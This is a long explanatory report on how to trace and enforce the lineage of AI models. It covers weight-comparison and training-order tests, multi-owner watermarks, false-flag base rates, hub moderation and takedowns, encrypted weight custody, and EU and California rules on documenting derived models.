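Both of those tests are research prototypes, but Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, is a free tool that runs on an ordinary processor. It compares two models or scans one against about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers.

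The kit first compares the models' configuration files. If these don't settle the matter, it compares five features of the weights:

- how the lists of numbers that represent different tokens relate to one another
- how long those lists are, in the geometric sense
- the small normalization layers, which fine-tuning barely changes
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- how closely corresponding layers match

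A weighted average of the five gives a score between 0 and 1. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a score above 0.75 is a high-confidence match and a score of 0.65 or less is no match.

In Cisco's test on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, the kit classified every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy correctly, including models that another organisation had released under a new name. Its four errors involved the heavily shrunken student model mentioned earlier and continued training with a completely rebuilt vocabulary. The test may overstate the kit's accuracy, because the documentation shows that Cisco used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, to set the weight of each feature.

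The first stage is a bigger concern. If two configuration files match closely enough, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" without relying on the weights. Yet Cisco's own Model Provenance Constitution does not accept a shared architecture as evidence of descent, and Cisco said when announcing the kit that a configuration file can't reveal whether someone copied the weights. The seven unrelated models in Thakur and Khoury's test had the same main dimensions as Llama 2. Cisco reports that the kit correctly distinguishes one of them, Open LLaMA, from Llama 2, so the problem may be rare. Still, anyone who gets a "Confirmed Match" should check that it rests on the weights before accusing anyone.

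### Testing a model's answers

An outsider can't compare weights when a company offers a model only as an online service. Comparing two models' answers instead is unreliable. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that independently trained models can behave more alike than a parent and its child if they learned from similar data.

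They use the order of the training data instead. Developers usually shuffle their data, and a model predicts passages it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. Suppose A's developer kept an ordered list of A's training passages. B inherits this difference from A, so it should also predict the later passages slightly better. A model unrelated to A should show no such pattern, even if it was trained on exactly the same passages, because its developer shuffled them differently.

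The tester takes a sample of passages and measures how probable the suspect model considers each one. Some passages are easier for any model, so the tester subtracts the corresponding figure from an unrelated reference model. The statistic is the rank correlation between the result and the passage's position:

ρ( log p_suspect(x) − log p_reference(x), position of x )

The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough passages. Because the order was random, the tester can calculate the exact probability, called the p-value, that an independent model would produce a correlation at least that strong by chance.

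Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public fine-tunes, with 1 to 12 billion weights each, of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers published their training data in order. In all but six cases the p-value was at most one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that erased A's traces also damaged the models. The test used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia fine-tune and five million for each OLMo fine-tune. It also worked when the service returned text without probabilities.

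The test also exposed a mistake in an honest developer's documentation. According to its model card, pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use, was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. The test instead linked the model to the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Sometimes the tester can't query the model and has only text it has already written, such as posts from a social media account. One method finds phrases in the text that match the training data and counts how many come from late in training. It needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most accounts produce. Another method repeats the last part of A's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text fits the original A better than the retrained versions. In a test on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, using two existing retrained versions, 640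 tokens were enough for a typical p-value of about one in 700, though results varied widely. In experiments on tiny models, this method stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as much text as the original training used.

The main obstacle is that the tester needs to know the order of the training data, which most developers keep secret. A's developer could run the test privately, but a court or a platform would have to take the result on trust. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order for a harmless part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles, so that others can repeat the test.

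### Planting a mark before release

A's developer can also prepare for a dispute by planting a watermark in A's weights. Most weight watermarks support only one owner. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) aims to let each developer in a chain add a mark without erasing the earlier ones.

Each developer has a secret key. The key selects groups of weights and assigns a plus or minus sign to each weight in a group. The software adds up the signed weights:

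z = Σ sign × weight

A positive z stands for 1 and a negative z for 0, so each group stores one bit. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, with the signs +, − and −. Then z = 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0, which stands for neither 1 nor 0. To store a 1 with a margin of 0.6, the software moves each weight by 0.2 in the direction of its sign. The weights become 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, and z becomes 0.6. Later fine-tuning may change all three weights, but z stays positive unless the changes lower it by 0.6 or more.

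The real groups are much larger, so each weight changes very little. The software repeats every bit in several parts of the model, and when someone checks the mark, it takes the majority value among each bit's copies. Different keys select mostly different weights, so the marks rarely interfere.

Zhang and colleagues marked three language models with between 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, then fine-tuned each one three times in succession, adding a new mark after each round. They repeated this with medical, legal and mathematical data. Every bit of all four marks was readable at every stage. Two older watermarks did much worse on the smallest model, and one of them often matched only about half its bits, no better than guessing. In a separate test with 12 developers, all 12 marks survived. Marking barely affected the smallest model, whose average accuracy on three general tests fell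 from 47.5% to 47.3% over the whole chain.

A verifier accepts a mark if at least 75% of its 32 bits match. One of 200 trials with wrong keys passed, a false alarm rate of 0.5%. With so few trials, the true rate could be between 0.1% and 2.8%. Random bits would pass about 0.35% of the time, so the result is close to chance. A longer mark would make false alarms far rarer, and Zhang and colleagues recovered a 512-bit mark without error.

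A false match becomes more likely as a verifier tries more keys on one model. If the false match rate is 0.5% per key, checking the keys of 100 developers who had nothing to do with the model would produce at least one false match about 39% of the time.

In the invented family, a watermark has an advantage over a lineage record because it doesn't depend on B's developer doing anything. That developer passed on nothing, but A's mark would still be in B's weights and probably in D's and E's. However, watermarks can't help with models that are already public without one, and they don't show the order in which developers worked.

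Developers don't seem to use such methods much. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. They also note that watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, and that researchers have no standard benchmark for combinations of these changes.

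### How the tests cope with different changes

| Test | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred residual signature | Score of 0.98, but 0.34 after very long further training | Score of 0.999 | Lower score if the model inherits only part of its weights | Finds no link |
| Knowledge evolution | Detects 97% to 99% in two language-model families | Not in the main experiments | Not in the main experiments | Detects 36% to 76%, for image classifiers |
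| Cisco's kit | Detects all ordinary fine-tunes | Detects all | Tested with merged adapters | Misses a much smaller student |
| Order of training data | p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ for 35 of 41 models | Not in the main experiments | Works on averages of several fine-tunes | Not in the main experiments |
| LineageMark | Reads all bits; 78% after unusually aggressive training | Reads all bits at 8 bits per weight, over 90% at 4 | Not tested | Not tested |

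Fine-tunes and quantized copies such as B and E are the easy cases. D is harder because it has two parents, both fine-tunes of A. A weight comparison should easily link D to A. Detecting C's involvement is more difficult, and it matters because the non-commercial restriction comes from C. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods focus on fine-tuning from a single parent, and that measuring how much each of several parents contributed is an unsolved problem.

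Distillation is the hardest case because F has none of E's weights. A mark in E's weights would not carry over to F, and the centred residual signature should show no link between the two models. Thakur and Khoury consider that result correct because they define lineage as inherited weights. It would be a miss under Cisco's definition, which includes distillation.

Shang and colleagues try to detect distillation by training a copy of the parent's architecture to imitate the suspect and then testing that copy. They detected 76% of students that classified 65% of images correctly, but only 36% of students that classified 49% correctly. The original model classified 90% correctly. They call the 76% result "almost perfect", which is too generous for a test that misses one student in four. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test may be more useful here because it doesn't depend on the suspect's architecture.

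Deliberate concealment makes a model's lineage harder to detect, and researchers have tested only some forms of it. Finding no link is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 models, and 100 of them are hidden derivatives of A. The platform runs a lineage test that detects 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models.

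| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden derivatives of A | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other models | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. The test is accurate, but there are so many unrelated models that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber all the hidden derivatives. A platform that automatically deleted every flagged model would delete about 11 unrelated models for each hidden derivative.

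The same test is much stronger evidence when there is already good reason to suspect a model. If 100 models are the subject of credible complaints and 50 of them are derivatives, the test would flag 45 correctly and fewer than one wrongly on average, so nearly 99% of its flags would be right.

Running a second test on the 1,089 flagged models could remove most of the false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would flag about 81 derivatives and 10 models that aren't derivatives, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two tests that both compare weights might be wrong about the same models.

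The platform could instead require a much higher score. To reduce false alarms to one, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.001%, which no one can establish with the benchmarks above. Cisco's errors all seem to be missed relatives, but even with no false alarms on 56 unrelated pairs, the true false alarm rate could still be about 5%.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test has an advantage here because its false alarm rate is derived from the random shuffling rather than estimated from a benchmark. With a threshold of one in 100 million, a sweep of 100,000 models would almost certainly produce no false alarms. But at five million tokens per model, the sweep would use half a trillion tokens, and the platform would also need A's training order.

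Scanning for every possible parent makes false matches more likely. If a tool compares a model with 150 base models, and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a model derived from none of them has a 78% chance of at least one false match, assuming independent errors. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but a scan still needs a higher threshold than a single comparison.

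A flag from a sweep can therefore justify a closer test or a private question to the uploader. Removal, a ban or a public accusation should require evidence from another source and a chance for the uploader to reply, because an innocent developer may be able to produce training logs or other proof of how they made the model.

### Mapping a whole platform

Researchers would like to use lineage tests to draw a family tree of all public models, which would show how far a flaw in A had spread. Casper and colleagues consider this desirable but not feasible with current methods and infrastructure. Thousands of new models may appear each day, and someone would have to test each one.

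Comparing every pair of repositories on Hugging Face is impractical, because its 2.9 million repositories make about 4.2 trillion pairs. Thakur and Khoury's test took five milliseconds for a pair of very small models, and at that speed one machine would need more than 600 years to test every pair. Comparing each repository with 150 base models would take about 25 days at the same speed, but real models are larger, and someone would have to download them all first.

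A list of base models also limits what a scan can find. D would match A but not C, since a fine-tune like C is unlikely to be on the list. The scan would reveal A's ban on surveillance but miss C's restriction to non-commercial use.

### Cursor and Kimi

The best-known recent case of an undeclared parent involved none of these tests. In 2026, Cursor, a US company that makes an AI programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. According to *“这就是Kimi”!马斯克冲上热搜,两度点赞中国AI公司月之暗面* (硬核半导, 2026), a post from a Chinese technology account, Cursor presented the model as its own work, but developers soon discovered its connection to Kimi. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

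Cisco cites the Composer 2 case as an example of why companies need to know where models come from. But Cisco's kit could not have settled the model's origin, because it requires downloadable weights and Cursor offers Composer 2 only as a service. An output test based on training order would have required Moonshot's records. Outsiders did have the weights for Reflection-70B and could compare them.

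Cisco describes Composer 2 as built on Kimi K2.5, as does Faisal (2026) in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. The consequences so far have been political. Faisal reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated how Chinese models spread through American companies. The committees wrote in their November 2026 report that Cursor's parent company planned to explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk.

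Building on an open-weight model is often legal. A lineage test can't show whether Cursor owed Moonshot anything, such as a visible credit, because that would depend on Kimi's licence and on any agreement between the companies.

### From a detected parent to its terms

Even if a test links E to A so strongly that nobody disputes the result, the company that sells surveillance cameras doesn't know whether it may use E.

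The first step is to establish the direction of descent, because a high score from the centred residual signature is consistent with E descending from A, A descending from E, or both descending from an older model. Release dates usually settle this, but a developer may publish a parent model long after its child.

The company also needs to know which licence applies. Matching the model to a family such as Gemma doesn't identify the licence, and the weights contain no trace of a later licence change or a private agreement.

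The path from A to E matters too, because a test that misses C also misses C's terms. If the test finds that F resembles E, the company still has to show how F's developer used E.

Thakur and Khoury warn that their scores do not prove ownership or wrongdoing by themselves, and they advise combining them with release records and human review. A test result is most useful as a reason to ask E's developer for the missing record. If E's developer signs a record that names A and C, the company can read their licences. If E's developer denies the link, A's developer can take the test result to a platform or a court.

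## Who could refuse a model whose record is missing or breached?

Suppose E's developer signs an accurate record that names D, C, B and A. The company that sells surveillance cameras can read the record and run E anyway. The ban has an effect only if someone checks the record and can refuse the model. That could be the website that hosts E, the company whose computers would run it or, if the weights are encrypted, whoever controls the key.

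### What Hugging Face does with lineage information

Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains that uploaders don't have to include a model card, so they can also skip the `base_model` field inside it. If they name a parent, Hugging Face works out the type of derivation, shows the parent on the model's page and lets visitors search for other models derived from that parent.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes a filter, added in May, that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. The filter presumably relies on what uploaders declare, in which case a fine-tune whose uploader left the parent field empty would appear among the original models.

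The site's main control over downloads is gated access, which makes people request access before downloading a model. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that the model's author has to switch this on. By default, the site approves every request automatically once the person has shared their contact details. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, note that authors can also make people agree to the licence at this stage.

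Model authors can review each access request themselves. Meta's review can take a few days, according to its *Hugging Face* page. Some honest users will probably fail it. In August 2026, a user called hallowheart posted *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, asking Meta to reopen a rejected request for one of its SAM 3 models. The user described the purpose as non-commercial robotics research at the Harbin Institute of Technology. The post gives no reason for the rejection, and one complaint can't show how common such cases are.

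A gate covers only the repository whose author set it up. If A's page has a gate and B's doesn't, anyone can download B, including everything B inherited from A.

### What a hub could verify at upload

The security company Protect AI already scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A hub could add lineage checks at the same point.

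| Check at upload | Problems it could reveal | Problems it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does a signature match the files and the account? | Files altered after signing | False statements by the signer |
| Do the named parents exist, with the stated hashes? | Misspelt, deleted or replaced parents | Parents the uploader left out |
| Do the child's terms include the parents' terms? | An Apache 2.0 label on a fine-tune of an older Gemma model | Private permission from the parent's owner |
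| Do the weights resemble those of the named parents? | A falsely named parent | A second parent; distillation |
| Is any file's hash on a list of removed models? | Exact copies | Copies with one changed weight |

A hub is well placed to compare an upload's weights with those of its parents because it already stores the models. It would need to test each upload only against the parents its uploader named, which would avoid the many false matches that come from searching a whole platform.

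None of this requires the hub to refuse a model. Refusing every upload without a complete record would shut out most honest developers, since most models are listed without a parent and almost none are signed. A warning on the model's page would burden uploaders much less, and a company's own software could read it. The form would also need an option for models trained from scratch, so that their developers don't get a warning when they have no parent to declare.

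### Removal under somebody else's licence

Hubs can also remove a model later, usually after a complaint. Anyone can report a Hugging Face repository, which opens a public discussion. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the reasons for a report as an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, and "other". Rights-holders can send a formal notice instead. Hugging Face's *takedown notices* lists 15 notices between June 2022 and July 2024, including one from Meta about its LLaMA model and two from Stability AI.

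Three of the 15 came from the developers of so-vits-svc, a tool for making models that convert one singing voice into another. Someone used it to make a model of Xi Jinping, China's leader, singing. Hugging Face disabled that model in 2023. In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, a moderator explained that the tool's terms of use prohibit "religious and political activities" and that they considered the model political. The moderator also cited the site's rule against impersonating people without their consent.

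Gorwa and Veale treat this as a case of a hub removing a fine-tuned model because one component in its supply chain had a custom licence. A ban like A's could therefore affect a descendant without a lawsuit.

The case also shows how arbitrary such enforcement can be. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion of a second removal on the same grounds, a commenter objected that the tool was licensed under the AGPL. That licence doesn't forbid political use and, like the GPL, leaves little room for extra restrictions, so a court might not have enforced the ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face still hosted similar models of Joe Biden. GitHub, which had received a comparable request from China in 2021, apparently refused to remove such tools worldwide. Hugging Face at first hid who had made the 2023 request and later attributed it to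 the rights-holder. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials had applied pressure.

Hugging Face's 2023 policy allowed it to restrict anything that violated "an applicable License", and Gorwa and Veale note that the company had no closed list of licences it would enforce. That gives some power to anyone who writes the terms for a popular component, whatever their political or religious views. Lineage records would increase this power, because a moderator could find all the component's declared descendants with one search. Before automating any removals, a hub should publish a list of the kinds of restriction it will enforce.

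Uploaders also need a way to object. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the site's rules captured in August 2026, describes one for intellectual property claims. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the person who complained then has 14 US business days to take legal action.

As with Books3, removing a file doesn't undo what people have already made with it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Kaggle took down a set of images after a journal complained about unauthorised use of its pictures. Many of the images that researchers had used to train a stroke prediction model actually showed people with Bell's palsy. Journals have retracted several papers that relied on problematic Kaggle datasets, but others have appeared since. The complaint concerned copyright, so a dataset with the same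 medical errors might still be online if no copyright owner had complained.

Even clear rules need someone to enforce them. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found models on Hugging Face that broke the site's policy on sexual content made without consent.

### Admission checks inside a company

A company can refuse to use a model on its own computers, regardless of what a hub decides. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that models, adapters and other components must pass before the company trains, fine-tunes or deploys anything with them. Each component comes with signed claims, which include the hash of its files. Some claims describe how it was trained, including the data, code and settings. Others describe its release, including the file format, malware scan results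 and the permissions the model needs to run.

The gate works as follows:

1. It checks the format of the files and claims, and enforces rules against formats that can run hidden code when a program loads them.
2. It verifies any signatures and build records.
3. It scans the files and software packages for malicious code.
4. For high-risk models, it can also use reports from a company's existing security tools, such as a warning that the model's software tried to contact an outside server.

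The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the component and records the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and is in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines the model and returns instructions to convert it to a safer format or obtain the missing evidence. If a trial run in an isolated environment reveals suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks the model.

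The paper reports no results, only a plan for testing the gate. Tan and colleagues intend to reproduce several known attacks and measure the share of steps that trigger at least one rule. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models, which matters just as much because a gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on the first measure. They will also measure delays and how often staff make exceptions.

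Neither group of claims includes the model's parents or its licence terms. As described, the gate could admit E to the camera company's servers if its files were safe to load. The release claims use CycloneDX, which has fields for parents and licence terms, so developers could add checks for them without a new format.

Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, demonstrates a working check that does read the licence. It runs on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of computers called a cluster. This cluster has no connection to the internet. Before it loads a model, it checks that:

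- the model comes from the site's own store, and the request identifies it by its hash
- the site's operator signed the model
- the operator also signed a bill of materials for it
- the bill of materials gives the licence as Apache 2.0 or MIT

In the demonstration, the cluster refused a model signed with the correct key because its bill of materials declared version 3 of the GPL. Mikhalev repeats the test every day with seven cases. The cluster has to admit one and refuse each of the other six under the rule it breaks.

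The check enforced the site's choice not to allow the GPL, and the model hadn't breached anything. Enforcing terms inherited from a model's ancestors is harder, as D shows. The table applies the rule to D as Mikhalev published it, in shortened form, and assumes that the operator signed everything.

| What the bill of materials contains | Result |
|---|---|
| D under MIT, no parents | Admitted |
| D under MIT, with C and its non-commercial licence listed as an ancestor | Admitted |
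| D under a custom licence that includes A's ban on surveillance | Refused |
| D under a non-commercial licence, plus a second model under MIT | Admitted |

The second result arises because the rule doesn't check ancestors. The last arises because the rule accepts the whole bill of materials if any model in it has an approved licence. A better rule would require every model in the bill, and every ancestor, to have acceptable terms. The third result harms honest users. A hospital with no interest in surveillance would still lose access to D, because the rule checks for approved licences, not whether the hospital would comply with a custom one.

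The operator signs the bill of materials, so someone at the company has to find out the correct licence first. The check applies only to that company's cluster. An employee could run D on a laptop, and the camera company could write a policy that accepts A's descendants. Admission checks therefore suit companies that want to comply and worry about mistakes. The company that runs the model also controls access to it, so a bad rule harms few people outside the company.

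### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer who wants control over other people's computers has to withhold something those people need. The Weight Custody Manifest withholds the key to encrypted weights. It was released in September 2026 by OPAQUE, a company that specialises in protected processors of the kind that can also attest to training. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the standard as meant for developers whose customers insist on running a valuable model on infrastructure the customers control. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer."

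Siddique also wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, which explains the design. If A's developer had used it instead of publishing the weights, the process would be:

1. A's developer encrypts the weights and writes a manifest that identifies them. The manifest also lists the conditions for release, including the hashes of approved programs for running the model and the hardware evidence required.
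2. The developer signs the manifest, and so does a custodian, which operates a service called a key broker.
3. The customer starts an approved program in a protected area of its processor. The program asks the broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the challenge, the program's hash and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the graphics processor provides evidence too.
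5. The broker confirms that the manifest is the one it was set up to trust. It then checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, whether the statement is recent, and whether the program's hash is on the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the program that supplied the evidence can open it. The program then decrypts the weights.
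7. The program has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and erase the key.

The one-time challenge prevents a customer from reusing old evidence, and the temporary key prevents someone from getting a usable key by passing on another machine's valid evidence.

The public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the broker and the customer's program together as ordinary software, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key, and it never loads any weights. The broker released the key when Siddique presented the hash of an approved program, and refused when given a different hash. Another 91 automated checks also passed, but they used invented certificates and skipped the cryptographic verification of graphics processors. These results show that the code follows its own rules, but they don't establish that the hardware keeps the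 weights secret.

OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. This is better evidence, but it comes from the company promoting the standard. As with attestation of training, an attacker who extracted a processor's signing key could still fool the broker. Siddique adds that an approved program isn't necessarily safe, because if it has a function that exports the weights, the customer can use it.

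The most useful feature for lineage is control over modification. If A's developer approved only a program that answers questions, B's developer could not fine-tune A without first defeating the protection. A's developer could also approve a fine-tuning program that encrypts the result and gives it its own manifest. Some of the standard's tests cover the lineage of derivatives, so its designers have evidently considered this.

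The conditions described so far cover software and hardware, but not what the model is used for. A camera company could run the approved program and ask it to analyse descriptions of passers-by. To prevent this, A's developer would have to choose customers carefully or build limits into the program. Encryption also does not stop customers from collecting the model's answers and training a student model on them, as F's developer did with E.

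Honest customers need suitable hardware and a working connection to the broker whenever a renewal is due. If they update the program that runs the model, the program's hash changes, and they have to wait for the developer and custodian to approve the new version. They could also lose a model their business depends on because of a payment dispute or because the broker goes out of business.

### Withheld and published weights

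The manifest works because the customer can't run the model without the key. Once a developer publishes weights unencrypted, or a customer extracts them from a protected model and posts them online, anyone with a copy can run them on a machine that does no checks. The makers of popular programs for running models could add a check, but many of these programs are open source, so a user could delete it.

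A developer keeps a great deal of control over weights it has never released. In June 2026, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. By contrast, Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models, describes release as irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

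The same episode is an argument against relying on withheld weights. A restriction meant for foreigners also cut off American customers, because the only reliable way to comply was to turn everything off. A key broker could similarly be pressured to cut off models that run in a customer's own building. Open weights protect users from such interruptions, which is one reason a developer might publish them despite losing the ability to enforce a ban on surveillance.

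Encryption comes too late for the models already on Hugging Face. Hubs and employers can make an improperly documented copy harder to find or use at work. This may stop people who would break the terms by accident, but someone determined to use E for surveillance needs only one copy.

### Should there be a central registry?

If each hub decides alone, people can move a banned model to another site. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models that recreate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". The users also built a website where anyone could enter a deleted model's hash and find the new copy.

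This is good evidence for a shared registry of removed models. The reporter found the copies using a list of hashes from two researchers. If Hugging Face had checked uploads against such a list, it could have flagged every exact copy automatically. A small hub with no legal staff could use the list too, and victims would not have to report the same model to one site after another.

The hash check would have worked only until uploaders learned to change the hash by altering one weight. A registry could use declared lineage to find altered copies, but people trying to evade a ban won't declare it. The registry would then have to use lineage tests, which can produce false matches.

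A more serious objection is that whoever runs the registry, or can put pressure on it, could get a model removed from every hub at once. When Hugging Face removed the Xi Jinping models and GitHub kept similar ones, users could still go to GitHub. Under a binding registry, the removal would have applied everywhere, even if it was a mistake.

A registry that lists permitted models would concentrate even more power than one that lists removed models. Every student and hobbyist would need an entry before a hub would accept their fine-tune, and the registry could block a model by not processing the application. People with unregistered copies could keep running them at home, so the burden would fall mainly on developers who follow the rules.

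Software Heritage, an archive of publicly available source code, is a partial example of how to share removals without centralising every judgement. Other organisations run copies of the archive, called mirrors. According to Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors*, mirrors must apply its list of removed items as soon as possible. Mirror operators also receive the reason for each removal, such as a copyright violation or harmful content, so they can judge whether it is justified in their own circumstances. The archive doesn't forward the original complaint, which protects the complainant's privacy but gives operators less information for that judgement.

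For AI models, hubs could follow this procedure for malware and sexual images of children, where a delay can do serious harm and a wrongly blocked file can be restored. Licence breaches are less urgent and much more open to dispute, so a registry should publish the signed complaint and the uploader's reply, and let each hub decide. Several registries would also help, because hubs and companies could stop using one that abused its position.

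## Do laws and official guidance require lineage records?

Neither the European Union nor California requires developers to publish a signed record of a model's parents. EU law makes some developers document their models for companies that build on them, and California makes some developers write one technical requirement into their licences. Official guidance goes further but is voluntary. The strongest pressure for lineage records may come from US government contracts. Two House committee chairmen want to keep Chinese open-weight models out of contract work, which would require knowing which models are derived from Chinese ones.

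### The EU's documentation duties

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, as large language models can. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the current text, lists the main duties:

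- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give information to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, such as a chatbot or a camera product
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's copy of the Act, which includes changes up to 27 July 2026, shows no changes to Article 53.

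The second duty matters most for governance signals. An annex sets out the minimum content, with "the acceptable use policies applicable" near the top, according to *Annex 12*, a copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If the camera company planned to build A into a product, A's provider would have to tell the company about the ban on surveillance. The annex does not require providers to name the model's parents. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap with a documentation form on which providers name any general-purpose models they modified to make theirs. The form covers the parents' names and versions but not their hashes.

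The duty also covers only one step, from A's provider to companies that build AI systems. Those companies don't have to pass the information on, and a developer who only fine-tunes A is not clearly entitled to it.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and distribute the model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't qualify, but one with narrow safety restrictions still may. A's ban on surveillance might therefore be compatible with the exemption.

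The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

Developers make many derivatives from openly released models, so the exemption removes the duty where the information is most likely to get lost. For example, the model cards for Alibaba's Qwen family omit the company's usage policy. If a Qwen model qualifies as open-source and has no systemic risk, Alibaba doesn't have to provide the annex's information, including any applicable use policy.

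### When a modifier becomes a provider

B's developer has duties under Article 53 only if the law treats them as the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and calls such cases exceptional. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a less rigid test, based on whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under this test, passing the compute threshold creates a presumption that it did.

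Suppose A has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common approximation for training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

B's developer then fine-tunes all of A's weights on 100 million tokens.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of A's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Threshold for a new provider | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33.3% |
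| B's fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0007% |

B's developer would need 50,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Even CodeLlama probably falls short, because Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-weight CodeLlama on roughly 500 billion more, or a quarter of the original compute. Merging and quantization use very little compute, so D's and E's developers would not become providers by this test. F is harder to classify because its developer may have trained it from scratch. If so, F could be a general-purpose model itself if it is large enough.

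If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. For B, the second figure is about 690 billion tokens, roughly a seventh of the true threshold. B's developer could therefore become a provider sooner because A's developer kept its compute secret. A lineage record that listed A's training compute would prevent this.

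A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. Like a lineage record, this account relies on the parent model's documentation for everything else. That documentation may not exist if the parent was exempt as an open-source model.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that stripping the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model made by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars. Someone who did this would almost certainly stay far below the EU compute threshold. The high threshold spares hobbyists and small companies a regulatory burden, but it also exempts most derivatives from the documentation duties in Article 53. Chae and colleagues similarly find that laws on safety disclosure mainly cover frontier models and leave a gap on model heritage.

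A lost licence term can also change who the provider is. The European Commission (2025) explains that a developer outside the EU can state clearly that its model is excluded from the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. Suppose A's licence contained such an exclusion and someone uploaded a copy of A without it. A company in Munich that sold a product containing the copy could unknowingly take on A's provider duties. Meta's Llama 4 policy probably doesn't exclude the EU market in this way, because it lets people in the EU use products that contain the model.

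### California's flow-down clause

California's AI Transparency Act is closer to a legal flow-down clause, although it concerns labels on AI-generated content, not lineage. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems create. The label must identify the developer, the system and its version. The requirement does not cover text.

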